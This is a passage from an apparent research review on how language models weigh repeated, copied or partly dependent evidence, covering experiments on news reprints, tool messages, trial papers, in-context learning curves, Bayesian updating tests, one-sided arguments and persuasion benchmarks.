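Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of these claims. Going from one report to three copies of it changed Llama's answer from false to true on 52 claims and phi4's on 55, and changed neither model's answer from true to false on any claim. Gemini Pro's answer changed from false to true on 22 claims and from true to false on 12, so the rise in its acceptance rate from 64% to 76% is not statistically significant. Gemini Flash already accepted nearly every claim after one report, so its acceptance rate could not rise much.

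Without the note, accepting more claims after three reports than after one could be reasonable, because the models couldn't know whether the papers had copied each other. Three reporters could easily write the same short sentence about a birthplace. The note stated that all the reports were reprints of one wire story, so the extra copies had a likelihood ratio of 1 and acceptance should have returned to the level for one report. The study's clearest evidence of double counting is that Llama and phi4 still accepted 74% and 82% of the claims with the note, compared with 6% and 21% after one report.

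Gemini Pro made the opposite error. It accepted none of the claims with the note, although it had accepted 64% after a single report without one. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person. When Metales and colleagues allowed it to answer "unsure", it always did. Gemini Pro apparently treated the note as evidence against the story, whereas a rational reader would have used it only to count the sources. A table listing the same wire-story number for each report, with no instruction, reduced its acceptance to 1%. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model.

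Outlet names had a large effect on the smaller models. Llama accepted no claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so its acceptance seems to have depended on the number of outlets. Both outlets and repetition affected phi4. When identical copies carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, acceptance was 55% in phi4 and 50% in Gemini Pro, lower than with invented papers. That could be reasonable, since rival agencies rarely publish the same sentence.

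Gemini Pro accepted every claim that arrived in three different wordings and 76% of those that arrived in identical copies. Llama accepted more claims with identical copies (71%) than with different wordings (34%). Different wording is some evidence of separate reporting, but it is weak evidence now that a language model can easily reword a story.

Llama and phi4 accepted ten copies less often than three. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop, because it still accepted 93% when three copies were mixed with seven reports on other subjects, which made the prompt as long as with ten copies. Llama's acceptance fell to 40% in that test, so length may explain its drop. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies reached the word limit before giving a verdict, but excluding them raises its acceptance only from 50% to 61%. Perhaps ten identical sentences look more like copying than three do. But phi4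 still accepted ten copies more than twice as often as a single report.

The effect persisted when the models could answer "unsure" as well as "true" or "false", with phi4 answering "true" to 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies. Copies had less effect when false claims contradicted facts the models already knew. Acceptance of these claims rose from 7% with no report to 24% with three copies in phi4, and from 6% to 16% in Gemini Pro. But the models resisted genuine updates to known facts about as strongly, so prior knowledge made them resist true claims as well as false ones.

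### Exact repeats of one message

Kawada and Kellis found much less double counting when they repeated one message word for word. They gave nine models arithmetic problems with a tool's wrong answer, and repeated the tool's message up to eight times in a row. They measured how far the messages moved the model's log odds towards the wrong answer. If a model treated the messages as independent, eight messages would move the log odds eight times as far as one. The table gives the average movement in natural-log units for four of the models.

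| Model | One message | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.6 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 22.6 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 28.6 |

In all nine models, eight repeated messages had between 0.8 and 1.3 times the effect of one. Gemma-4-E4B was the clearest exception to this general discounting because it moved a little further each time the number of messages doubled, but its total shift was still far smaller than eight independent messages would justify. A rational reader would give the repeats no extra weight, since a calculator that makes an error once will normally make it again.

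The models did respond to a second message that was not a repeat, such as a user's statement after a tool's output. But two such messages together moved the models less than the sum of their separate effects, and the shortfall was 39% to 71% of the first message's effect. If each message alone would move a model by 20 units, the two together would move it by about 26 to 32, which is too little if the sources are independent.

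These results are compatible with the news experiment if models use labels to decide what counts as a new source. Kawada and Kellis's repeats all came from one tool, while the news reports carried different outlet names, and Llama 3.2 stopped accepting the copies once they had the same name. But labels can't fully explain the results, because phi4 accepted many claims after three copies from one outlet, and the models Schuster and colleagues tested moved strongly when one user's table appeared twice. The size of the first response may also matter. A single tool message moved the models by at least 14 units, a factor of more than a million in the odds, while Llama 3.2 still didn't accept most claims after one news report.

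### Two papers from one medical trial

Copies are an extreme case of sources that share evidence. Sources can also overlap only in part. Medical researchers often publish several papers on one clinical trial, and the later papers may add some information by analyzing the same patients in new ways, but they don't count as a second trial. The *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, therefore treats the study as the unit of interest and recommends linking all the papers about it.

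*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow this principle. One test claim was that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. In a recognition task, the model received the main paper on a trial called STRIVE, then a later analysis of STRIVE and a paper on a separate trial called ARISE, and had to pick which of those two was independent of the first. In a separate conversation, it received the main STRIVE paper and one additional paper, and gave a combined judgment that included whether the additional paper provided independent corroboration.

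GPT-5.5 chose the independent trial in all ten recognition attempts for each of three medical topics, but in the combined judgments it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts. In 45 control runs on nine topics, with either an exact repeat or no new evidence, it always treated the evidence as duplicated or unchanged. A developer who tested GPT-5.5 only with verbatim copies would therefore have missed the error.

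The recognition task was easier in one respect, because it asked directly how the papers were related, while the combined judgment asked for many things at once. GPT-5.5 may not have considered how the papers were related without a prompt. On one topic, the error disappeared when Krishna and colleagues either told GPT-5.5 how the papers were related or stated a general rule about papers from the same study. On two later topics, GPT-5.5 made the error in four of five attempts. When the prompt included study identifiers and an instruction to combine evidence by trial, the model did not make the error and still gave credit to the independent trials.

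The same remedy had no effect on Qwen3-4B or Gemma-3-4B, which still made the error in every attempt. As in the news experiment, explicit information about shared origins helps only some models.

The study is small, and its 15 out of 15 result covers only three medical cases because repeated attempts used the same input. It also measured only how GPT-5.5 labeled its evidence. Krishna and colleagues chose this measure because a second paper from the same trial can justify somewhat more confidence, and they had no exact figure for how much. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5.5 misdescribed its evidence, but not that it became too sure of the claim.

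### An exact test with partly dependent reports

Shao and colleagues designed a test in which the correct increase in confidence is known. Each problem has a hidden state, either 1 or 0, with a stated prior probability. Two sources each form a reading of the state, which is right with probability a. Each source then issues three reports, and each report reverses the source's reading with probability e. A single report is right either because both steps went correctly or because two errors cancelled out:

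a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = 0.65

Shao and colleagues kept this reliability at 0.65 and varied the correlation between errors in reports from the same source.

| Correlation | Source's reading is right (a) | Report reverses the reading (e) | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.350 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.749 | 0.199 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.688 | 0.101 | 1.27 |
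| 1 | 0.650 | 0 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0, each source reads the state perfectly but reverses 35% of its reports at random, so the reports are independent even though they share a source. At a correlation of 1, the source passes on its reading without error, so its reports are copies. If two of a source's three reports agree and the third disagrees, the three together provide exactly as much evidence as one report at any correlation below 1.

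Suppose the prior is even, the correlation is 0.3, one source reports 1 three times, and the other reports 1 twice and 0 once. The six reports together count as 1.70 + 1 = 2.70 independent reports that the state is 1. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, so the posterior is 0.84. A reader who treated all six as independent would count five reports against one and get a posterior of 0.92.

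The prompt gave the models all these parameters and identified the source of every report. Shao and colleagues compared the models' ordinary answers with their answers when told to count only the earliest report from each source. In the example, if the earliest report from each source is a 1, following this instruction gives a probability of 0.78, which is too low. The error is larger when the reports are independent. Six independent reports that agree should raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.98, but following the instruction still gives 0.78.

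### Why "count each source once" made the best models worse

The test covered 2,976 problems. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in all but three of their 5,952 answers. With the instruction, both followed the rule in every problem, replacing correct answers with less accurate ones. The table shows the change in the average squared distance from the exact posterior. A positive number means the instruction made the answers worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 is a smaller model.

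| Correlation | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.044 | +0.030 |
| 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.007 |
| 0.6 | +0.012 | −0.010 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.030 |

An average squared error of 0.044 corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. The instruction reduced accuracy except when the reports were copies. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol would have scored perfectly on a test of whether they followed the rule, even though their accuracy fell.

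The instruction helped Haiku 5.5 when the reports were highly correlated, because the model had been giving them too much weight. When the reports were fully dependent, it counted three copies as 2.9 independent reports, and the instruction removed almost all of the resulting error. Two older open models made the same mistake, with Qwen2.5-32B counting three copies as 3.4 independent reports and Gemma-3-27B counting them as 5.5.

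OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Luna improved for a different reason. Its ordinary answers often repeated the prior, so it was using the reports too little. With independent reports, the instruction made it more accurate, even though it gave the rule's answer in only one of the 415 problems where that answer differed from the prior. A developer therefore has to measure a model's ordinary answers before deciding whether such an instruction will help.

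The uninstructed answers of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol imply that language models can avoid double counting. Both could calculate how much a partly redundant report adds, and they gave a verbatim copy and a paraphrase almost the same weight. But both could reason before answering, while Haiku 5.5 and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the models themselves rather than from reasoning.

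The prompt also made the task a probability exercise by supplying every necessary number. In a follow-up on 998 problems, Shao and colleagues withheld a, e and the correlation, and instead described the dependence in words, using one of four levels. Opus 5.5 then came within 0.001 of the original posterior in 319 problems and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435, compared with all 998 when they had the numbers. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because nobody can recover an exact correlation from a verbal description. Both models still gave agreeing reports less weight when the dependence was stronger. The experiment therefore separates calculation, which the best models do well, from estimating dependence, which is also necessary when reading ordinary documents.

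A gentler instruction avoided most of the harm. It stated that copies and rewordings add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the model should not overcount or undercount them. It never increased the average squared error of the four newer models by more than 0.0002. But when the reports were copies, it reduced Haiku 5.5's error by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict rule.

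### Removing copies before a model sees them

Since Llama 3.2 and phi4 ignored the note about a shared source, Metales and colleagues also tried changing the evidence. Their software linked reports that appeared to be copies into a chain, and the model judged each claim after seeing only the earliest report from each chain. They trained another small model on the claims that passed, so it could learn any false claim that got through.

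In a simulated stream of news, each false claim had one original report and ten copies. The filter lowered the share of false claims that the judges accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted by at most 4.2 points on average. It helped Gemini Flash least, because that model often accepted a claim from a single report, without any copies.

Text matching can miss copies. The software linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals. At that rate, it has a 57% chance of missing at least one of ten copies, and a missed copy looks like a second source to the judge. The software linked none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded.

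Metales and colleagues therefore added a test based on content, which measures the share of names, dates, numbers and quotations in a later report that did not appear in the earlier one. If the share is below 40%, the software treats the later report as a copy. The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly merged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the versions that journalists had written of a story from the same source, because journalists usually add details. The test also does not measure what a report asserts, so it can't distinguish a minister's denial from a confirmation if both contain the same names.

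They then inserted the invented claims into real articles and ran the full filter on those articles. The table shows the share of claims that phi4 and Llama 3.2 accepted.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, with reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, with rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, with rewrites that add invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
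| False, from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The figures for reprints overstate how well the filter works, because the researchers used the same text-matching software to find the reprints. The figures for rewrites don't have this problem. Removing the copies lowered Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims by 10 points, because repetition had raised it too. phi4's fell by only 2.4 points.

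Like the instruction to count each source once, the filter can discard real evidence. If an article adds a new witness to an agency story and the filter merges the two, the judge won't see that witness. The content test usually avoids this by keeping such articles separate, but they then count as fully independent. Requiring two chains before accepting a claim was worse. In the simulation, where half of the true claims came from a single source, that rule rejected half of the true claims and still accepted 57% of the copied false ones.

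The filter made almost no difference when two outlets agreed on a false claim without copying each other, because there were no copies to remove. Metales and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text for signs of dependence, such as who owns the outlets, which agency they credit and how soon one report follows another.

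## What happens when examples or arguments number in the dozens or hundreds?

A long prompt can change a model's answers even if it contains no arguments. After a few dozen examples of one kind of answer, a model will often give the same kind, even if it would have answered differently without them. There is less evidence about large numbers of arguments. In one study of three to seven one-sided arguments, the number of arguments had no consistent effect. In another, extra rounds of discussion changed models' actions more than their stated opinions.

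### How examples change answers without arguing for them

Suppose a prompt contains thirty film reviews, with the label "negative" after every enthusiastic one and "positive" after every hostile one. The prompt contains no argument for reversing the labels, but the examples are strong evidence that the next label will be reversed too, so a model that predicts the text well will reverse it. Researchers call this in-context learning because the prompt changes the model's behaviour without retraining.

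One theory treats in-context learning as Bayesian updating about which pattern the text follows. For a prompt x and a possible answer y, the model's probability is:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) × p(c | x)

The sum runs over the patterns c that the model learned in training, such as ordinary labels and reversed labels. p(c | x) is the posterior probability of a pattern given the prompt x, and p(y | c) is the probability of the answer y under that pattern. Each new example changes p(c | x).

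The likelihood ratio of an example therefore concerns how the text will continue, not whether a claim about the world is true. Fifty wrong answers to arithmetic problems are good evidence that the text will give a wrong answer to the next one, but they are no evidence about the correct answer. A model that answers wrongly after reading them may still be predicting the text well. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, found that enough examples can weaken behaviour a model learned in later training.

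### The shape of the curve

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how the effect grows with the number of examples. They asked small models whether various statements were something the model would say. Each prompt first gave up to 128 similar questions, all answered as a particular character would, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. As the number of examples increased, the probability that the model answered in character changed slowly at first, then rose quickly, then levelled off.

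Earlier work had described such results with a power law. It predicts the model's surprise at the nth example, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer:

surprise = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the size of the initial surprise, K is the level that remains after very many examples, and α sets how fast the surprise falls. If α is 0.5 and K is 0, quadrupling the number of examples halves the surprise.

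Bigelow and colleagues turn this into a curve for the model's belief. If the nth example adds an amount of evidence proportional to n^(−α), then N examples together add an amount roughly proportional to N^(1−α). The log odds that the text follows the new pattern are then:

log odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, and γ sets how much the examples count. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)), which gives an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. It passes 0.5 when the log odds are zero, at this number of examples:

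N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

For instance, let b be −4, γ be 1 and α be 0.5. The crossover then comes at 4², or 16 examples.

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of following the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.98 |

The first four examples raise the probability by 10 points, while the sixteen after the ninth raise it by 46. Someone who tested the model with only four examples would conclude that examples hardly matter. Yet no example in the middle of the curve shifts the log odds especially far. The first example adds 1 to the log odds, and the seventeenth adds only 0.12. The change looks sudden because a given shift in log odds changes a probability most when it is near 0.5.

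If every example counted as much as the first, the crossover would come after 4 examples instead of 16. Some discount is reasonable because examples in one prompt usually share an origin. But Clemen and Winkler's formula limits the combined value of reports with correlated errors, while this curve rises without limit. With α at 0.5, a hundred examples count as much as ten would at the first example's rate, and ten thousand count as much as a hundred would. Enough examples would therefore overcome any prior.

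The curve's predictions for data left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B. Bigelow and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity directly by adding a vector associated with the character, which in their formula shifts b by a constant amount. They left out data from particular strengths of this intervention, so the fit had already used every number of examples at other strengths. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the effects of the examples and the vector add up in log odds, but not evidence that the curve would hold beyond 128 examples.

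The number of examples needed varied with the task and the model. Llama-3.1-70B began to answer in character after a few, while Llama-3.1-8B often needed more. Reversing the labels in a test of financial news took many more examples than adopting a character.

### Several formulas fit about equally well

Arora and colleagues compared four formulas on seven models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The error in the table is the typical gap between the formula's predictions and the model's probabilities, as a share of the average probability.

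| Curve | Formula | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | C × n^(−α) + K | 16.8% |
| Bounded power law | C × (1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + K | 16.4% |
| Logistic | C / [1 + (n/n₀)^(−α)] + K | 16.0% |
| Bayesian | given below | 16.3% |

The constant n₀ sets where a curve bends. The Bayesian formula is derived from repeated use of Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, the text follows either the right pattern (+) or a wrong one (−), and the probability of the next correct answer after n examples is:

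[ρ₊ × P₊^(En+1) + ρ₋ × P₋^(En+1)] / [ρ₊ × P₊^(En) + ρ₋ × P₋^(En)]

The two ρ values are the prior probabilities of the patterns, the two P values are the probabilities of a correct answer under each pattern, and E is how much one example counts. Each example multiplies the odds of the right pattern by (P₊/P₋)^E. If P₊ is 0.9, P₋ is 0.3 and E is 1, each example triples the odds, so prior odds of 1 to 99 become 81 to 99 after four examples and 243 to 99 after five.

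In this formula the factor stays the same for every example, while in Bigelow and colleagues' curve it shrinks. Both papers call their accounts Bayesian, but the accounts differ on how much the hundredth example adds. The differences in error are too small to show which is right. Because formulas with no Bayesian basis fit as well as theirs, Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that models are Bayesian learners. Their formula did predict better in small models that they trained from scratch. When they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points, its error on the rest was 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the power law and more for the other two.

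### Direct tests of Bayesian updating

A better test is whether models behave in ways that violate Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the martingale property, which means that a Bayesian reader can't expect its prediction to drift in a known direction. Suppose a reader with no initial opinion about a coin sees two heads and one tail, and gives the next toss a 0.6 chance of heads. Another head would raise the prediction to 0.667, and a tail would lower it to 0.5. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.6 (0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5). In three experiments, models violated this property, and their uncertainty didn't fall with more data as Bayes' rule requires. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

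The direction of the error seems to depend on model size. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open-weight models 100 tosses of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, a reader who started with no opinion should give the next toss a 0.745 chance of heads. The smaller models' estimates were often too close to 0.5, while those of the larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, were often too close to 0 or 1.

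The wording of the question may explain part of the second error. The task was to predict the next flip, and the best single prediction for a coin that favours heads is always heads. A probability of 0.95 on heads may therefore reflect confidence that "heads" is the right prediction, rather than an estimate that the coin lands heads 95% of the time. The smaller models' predictions could also differ visibly depending on whether the same tosses arrived one per message or together in a single prompt.

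Samanta and colleagues also tested whether models used what they inferred. Each model read 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this didn't reliably make their predicted ratings accurate. This gap resembles the one between how a model judges a proposed solution and whether it adopts that solution.

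Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models' probabilities were consistent and how close they came to the exact posterior. A bettor could exploit inconsistent probabilities. For example, a model that gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to its opposite should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that always returns exactly 1. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule, but recent reasoning models calculated exact posteriors, stayed accurate over more than ten pieces of evidence and, when they could run code, closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

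The exact tests used a prior fixed in advance and evidence generated by a known process, in this case experiments on fictional proteins. The models therefore had a fully specified problem, as in Shao and colleagues' test of dependent reports, unlike a reader of arguments in prose.

Filbry and colleagues also describe earlier findings that models weight evidence by its position in the prompt, and that models are Bayesian only on average over different orderings. Bigelow and colleagues averaged each point on their curves over 100 random sequences of examples, so a smooth curve can hide large differences between prompts that contain the same examples in a different order.

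### How many new observations a belief is worth

Li and colleagues distinguish a belief's content, meaning what it predicts now, from its weight, meaning the number of new observations it is worth, much as Griffin and Tversky did for evidence. To measure weight in their coin experiment, they compare how much the old tosses and the newly added ones influence the model's final estimate. They fit this equation to the results:

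estimate = constant + a × π + S × κ

The proportion of heads is π in the old tosses and κ in the new ones. The slope a measures how much the old evidence still influences the estimate, and S measures the influence of the new evidence. If m is the number of new tosses, the weight of the old belief is:

w = m × a/S

Suppose an ideal observer has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more. With a uniform prior, which counts as two extra tosses, a is 64/82, or 0.78, and S is 16/82, or 0.195. The weight is 16 × 0.78/0.195, which is 64, the number of old tosses. A model with slopes of 0.60 and 0.36 would have a weight of about 27, so it would be treating 64 tosses as if they were 27. A general tendency to give answers close to 50% doesn't affect the weight, because it shrinks both slopes by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

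Li and colleagues gave nine open-weight models the same evidence in two forms, a list of all 64 outcomes in order and a summary of the number of heads and tails. They also asked for the estimate in two ways, as the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or as the probability of heads on the next toss. The correct weight is 64 in every column of the table.

| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
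|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | no usable answers | no usable answers | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models treated the 64 observations as if there were 20 to 53 of them when they were presented as a record, and 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The record figure for Llama-3.1-8B means little, because the model's estimate barely changed with the record.

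A simple preference for longer text doesn't explain these errors. The record is longer than the summary, but which one had more weight depended on how the question was worded. The summary had more weight in seven of the eight models with usable answers when the question was about the next hundred tosses, but in only three of nine when it was about the next toss.

A more direct comparison gave similar results. The researchers selected records and summaries that had led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran on their own machines, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary, and in Qwen3-32B it moved equally far after both. So two copies of a model can start with nearly the same estimate for a coin and reach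 different estimates after seeing the same new tosses.

The position of the new tosses also mattered. When they appeared on a separate line under their own heading, Llama-3.1-8B's probability for the next outcome responded to them with a slope of 0.36, compared with an ideal of about 0.20. When the same tosses continued the line of old ones, the slope was zero. The same change lowered Qwen3.8-27B's slope from 0.76 to 0.18.

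The weight given to bare assertions was the most sensitive to wording. When the prompt reported a source's claim about the chance of heads, Qwen3-8B gave the claim as much weight as 288 tosses when asked about the next hundred tosses, but as much as 10 when asked about the next toss. This matters for arguments because a persuader can choose to list observations, summarise them or just assert a conclusion.

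### Why writing out the counts helps

Li and colleagues suggest that a model recomputes its belief from the text each time it answers, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence, and that the weight it gives the evidence depends on what it picks up from the text. When they hid the first 48 of 64 outcomes from the later stages of Llama-3.1-8B's processing, the weight fell from 14 to 4, even though those 48 had been visible when the model processed the remaining 16.

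Another test produced a belief with no text behind it. The researchers changed the models' internal activity so that the models gave the answer a different record would have produced. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, 16 new tosses largely erased this change, while an irrelevant passage of the same length did not. Beliefs based on real records survived the new tosses better. But Qwen3.8-27B kept the artificial belief about as well as one based on a real record, so the explanation may not apply to every type of model.

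The problem largely went away when Li and colleagues let three of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B, reason before answering. The models usually wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. The 64 observations were then worth 58 to 67 observations, whether they came as a record or a summary. Most of the remaining errors were miscounts. Answers matched the true counts 64% to 79% of the time after a record and 94% to 99% of the time after a summary.

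Reasoning over a record also used a median of about 1,900 to 11,100 tokens per answer, and it helped only because the evidence could be counted. When the prompt contained a source's claim instead, the same model switched between rules, sometimes ignoring the claim and sometimes combining it with the tosses.

Leading commercial models did better than the open ones. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon gave the 64 observations a weight of 58 to 64, whether they came as a record or a summary. Claude Opus 5.5, which always reasons at least briefly, gave them a weight of 66. GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning, gave them a weight of 67 to 72 as a record but only 39 to 49 as a summary. So even in a recent model, the form of the evidence can change its weight when the amount stays the same.

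### Three to seven arguments for one side

Arguments are harder to count than coin tosses because a second argument may add a new reason or restate the first. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) tested distinct arguments on 30 controversial questions about history, politics and religion. Each question had its own list of three to seven one-sentence arguments for one answer. Five open-weight models answered every question 50 times with the arguments and 50 times without them, and the study used the majority answer.

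The arguments often changed the result. When they appeared as a single block of text, the share of questions to which Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" rose from 10% to 43%. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 13% to 60%. The arguments did not make a model oppose their viewpoint more often in any setting.

The number of arguments had no clear effect. In some settings, models changed their answers on questions with every number of arguments from three to seven, and in others only on questions with three or four. This is weak evidence that number doesn't matter, because each question had a fixed list of arguments, and answers to the questions with seven may have been harder to change for other reasons. With 30 questions and five list lengths, each length also had only six questions on average. A better test would ask the same question with three of its arguments and then with all seven.

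The extra text alone didn't cause the change. When Cisneros-Velarde replaced each list with arguments about a different question, Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to about 7% of the questions, slightly fewer than with no arguments. The arguments therefore had to be about the question being asked to have their effect. The study didn't test whether strong arguments worked better than weak ones on the same subject.

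The layout of the arguments also changed their effect. One version of the prompt presented them as a conversation in which the model had already accepted each one. For gpt-oss-120b, this raised the share of "yes" answers by only 3 points, compared with 47 for the plain block. When the question instead asked whether the model agreed, the conversation raised agreement by 53 points and the block by 37. The arguments were the same in all four cases, and a record of having accepted them adds no evidence, so a rational reader would respond equally to both layouts.

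### Long discussions and long reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied much longer prompts. A model answered a question, did a related task, and then answered the question again. In some tests, the task was up to ten rounds of debate or persuasion with another model. In others, the model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did its own web research. The table shows how often the stated belief changed.

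| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable. The reading and research concerned political topics such as gun control, while the discussions were about moral dilemmas and requests that the researchers chose because some models accept them and others refuse. That choice may have made changes of mind easier to produce. Some answers might also have changed without any discussion, because the researchers asked twice.

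Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving the model a task in which its choice of action implied an opinion. After a debate, GPT-5's behaviour changed in 40.6% of cases, less often than its stated belief. Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour changed in 40.0% of cases, more often than its stated belief (24.9%). Testing only stated opinions can therefore miss changes in behaviour.

The researchers varied the number of rounds of persuasion between two and ten for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the change in stated belief came early, while changes in behaviour kept growing with more rounds. A later round could contain a new argument, repeat an old one or just continue the pressure, and the experiment doesn't separate these. Stated beliefs may have levelled off early because the persuader used its best arguments first, or because the model gave way quickly and had no further to move.

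The pattern was different when models read political books. The researchers gave them extracts of about 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens from four books, two conservative and two progressive. Longer extracts from the conservative books generally changed more answers. Any change from the progressive books usually came early, and further reading added little. The models' initial views may partly explain this difference. GPT-5, for example, gave the conservative answer to only 22% of the survey questions before reading, so it had more room to move in that direction.

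A longer extract contains more arguments as well as more words, and Geng and colleagues tried to separate the two. For ten survey topics, they found the sentences in each text that were closest in meaning to the topic, then gave the model either the text without those sentences or only those sentences. Grok 4 shifted in 90% of cases with the full conservative texts, and still in 90% with the 200 most relevant sentences removed. They conclude that the general framing of a long text drives the change more than specific information about the topic.

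The other half of the test weakens that conclusion. Grok 4 still shifted in 77% of cases when it read only the ten most relevant sentences, and in 90% when it read fifty. Adding the rest of the book to the ten sentences raised the rate by only 13 points. A short selection thus worked nearly as well as the whole book, as did the book without its most relevant passages. Either one may have been enough to show the text's political direction. If so, most of the book only added length to the context for the survey question.

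## What do persuasion benchmarks and group-pressure tests show?

Persuasion benchmarks show that another party can often argue a language model out of its answer, but most of them don't separate the effects of better arguments, more text and plain pressure. Experiments that change only the setting in which an argument appears are more informative. In one, eight models accepted the same counter-argument 56% of the time when a user raised it against their answer, and 44% of the time when the models compared it with their answer side by side. Models also give up right answers when several peers state a wrong one without reasons, although following a majority is sometimes rational.

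### How a persuasion benchmark works

In most benchmarks, the receiver gives an initial answer, the persuader argues for a different one in one or more messages, the receiver answers again, and the researchers score the change. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, had receivers rate their agreement with a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). Another model then argued for the claim, whether or not it agreed, in one message in the short version and up to four in the long one. Of the claims, 961 were matters of opinion, such as whether companies should be free to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 were false answers to factual questions.

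The score is the change in agreement as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

- if agreement rises: (final − initial) / (5 − initial)
- if agreement falls: (final − initial) / (initial − 1)

A receiver that moves from 2 to 4 scores 0.67, while one that moves half as far, from 4 to 5, scores 1. The division is meant to make receivers with different starting points comparable, but it magnifies small moves near the ends of the scale.

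Among the models tested, which date from 2023 and 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were the most effective persuaders. The models being persuaded generally shifted their positions more after several messages than after one. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini resisted false answers much better than the others, but were more flexible on matters of opinion.

Some of the measured change may be noise. Bozdag and colleagues asked the receivers for their initial opinion five more times. Llama-3.1-8B's starting score matched its most frequent answer on only 16% of the opinion claims. The other four models' starting scores matched on 57% to 75%, though their scores usually differed by less than a point.

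The benchmark doesn't match messages for length, and it has no independent measure of argument quality. Bozdag and colleagues did ask three models to pick the more persuasive of two arguments that people had rated. The models' picks matched the human ratings 49% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What extra turns add

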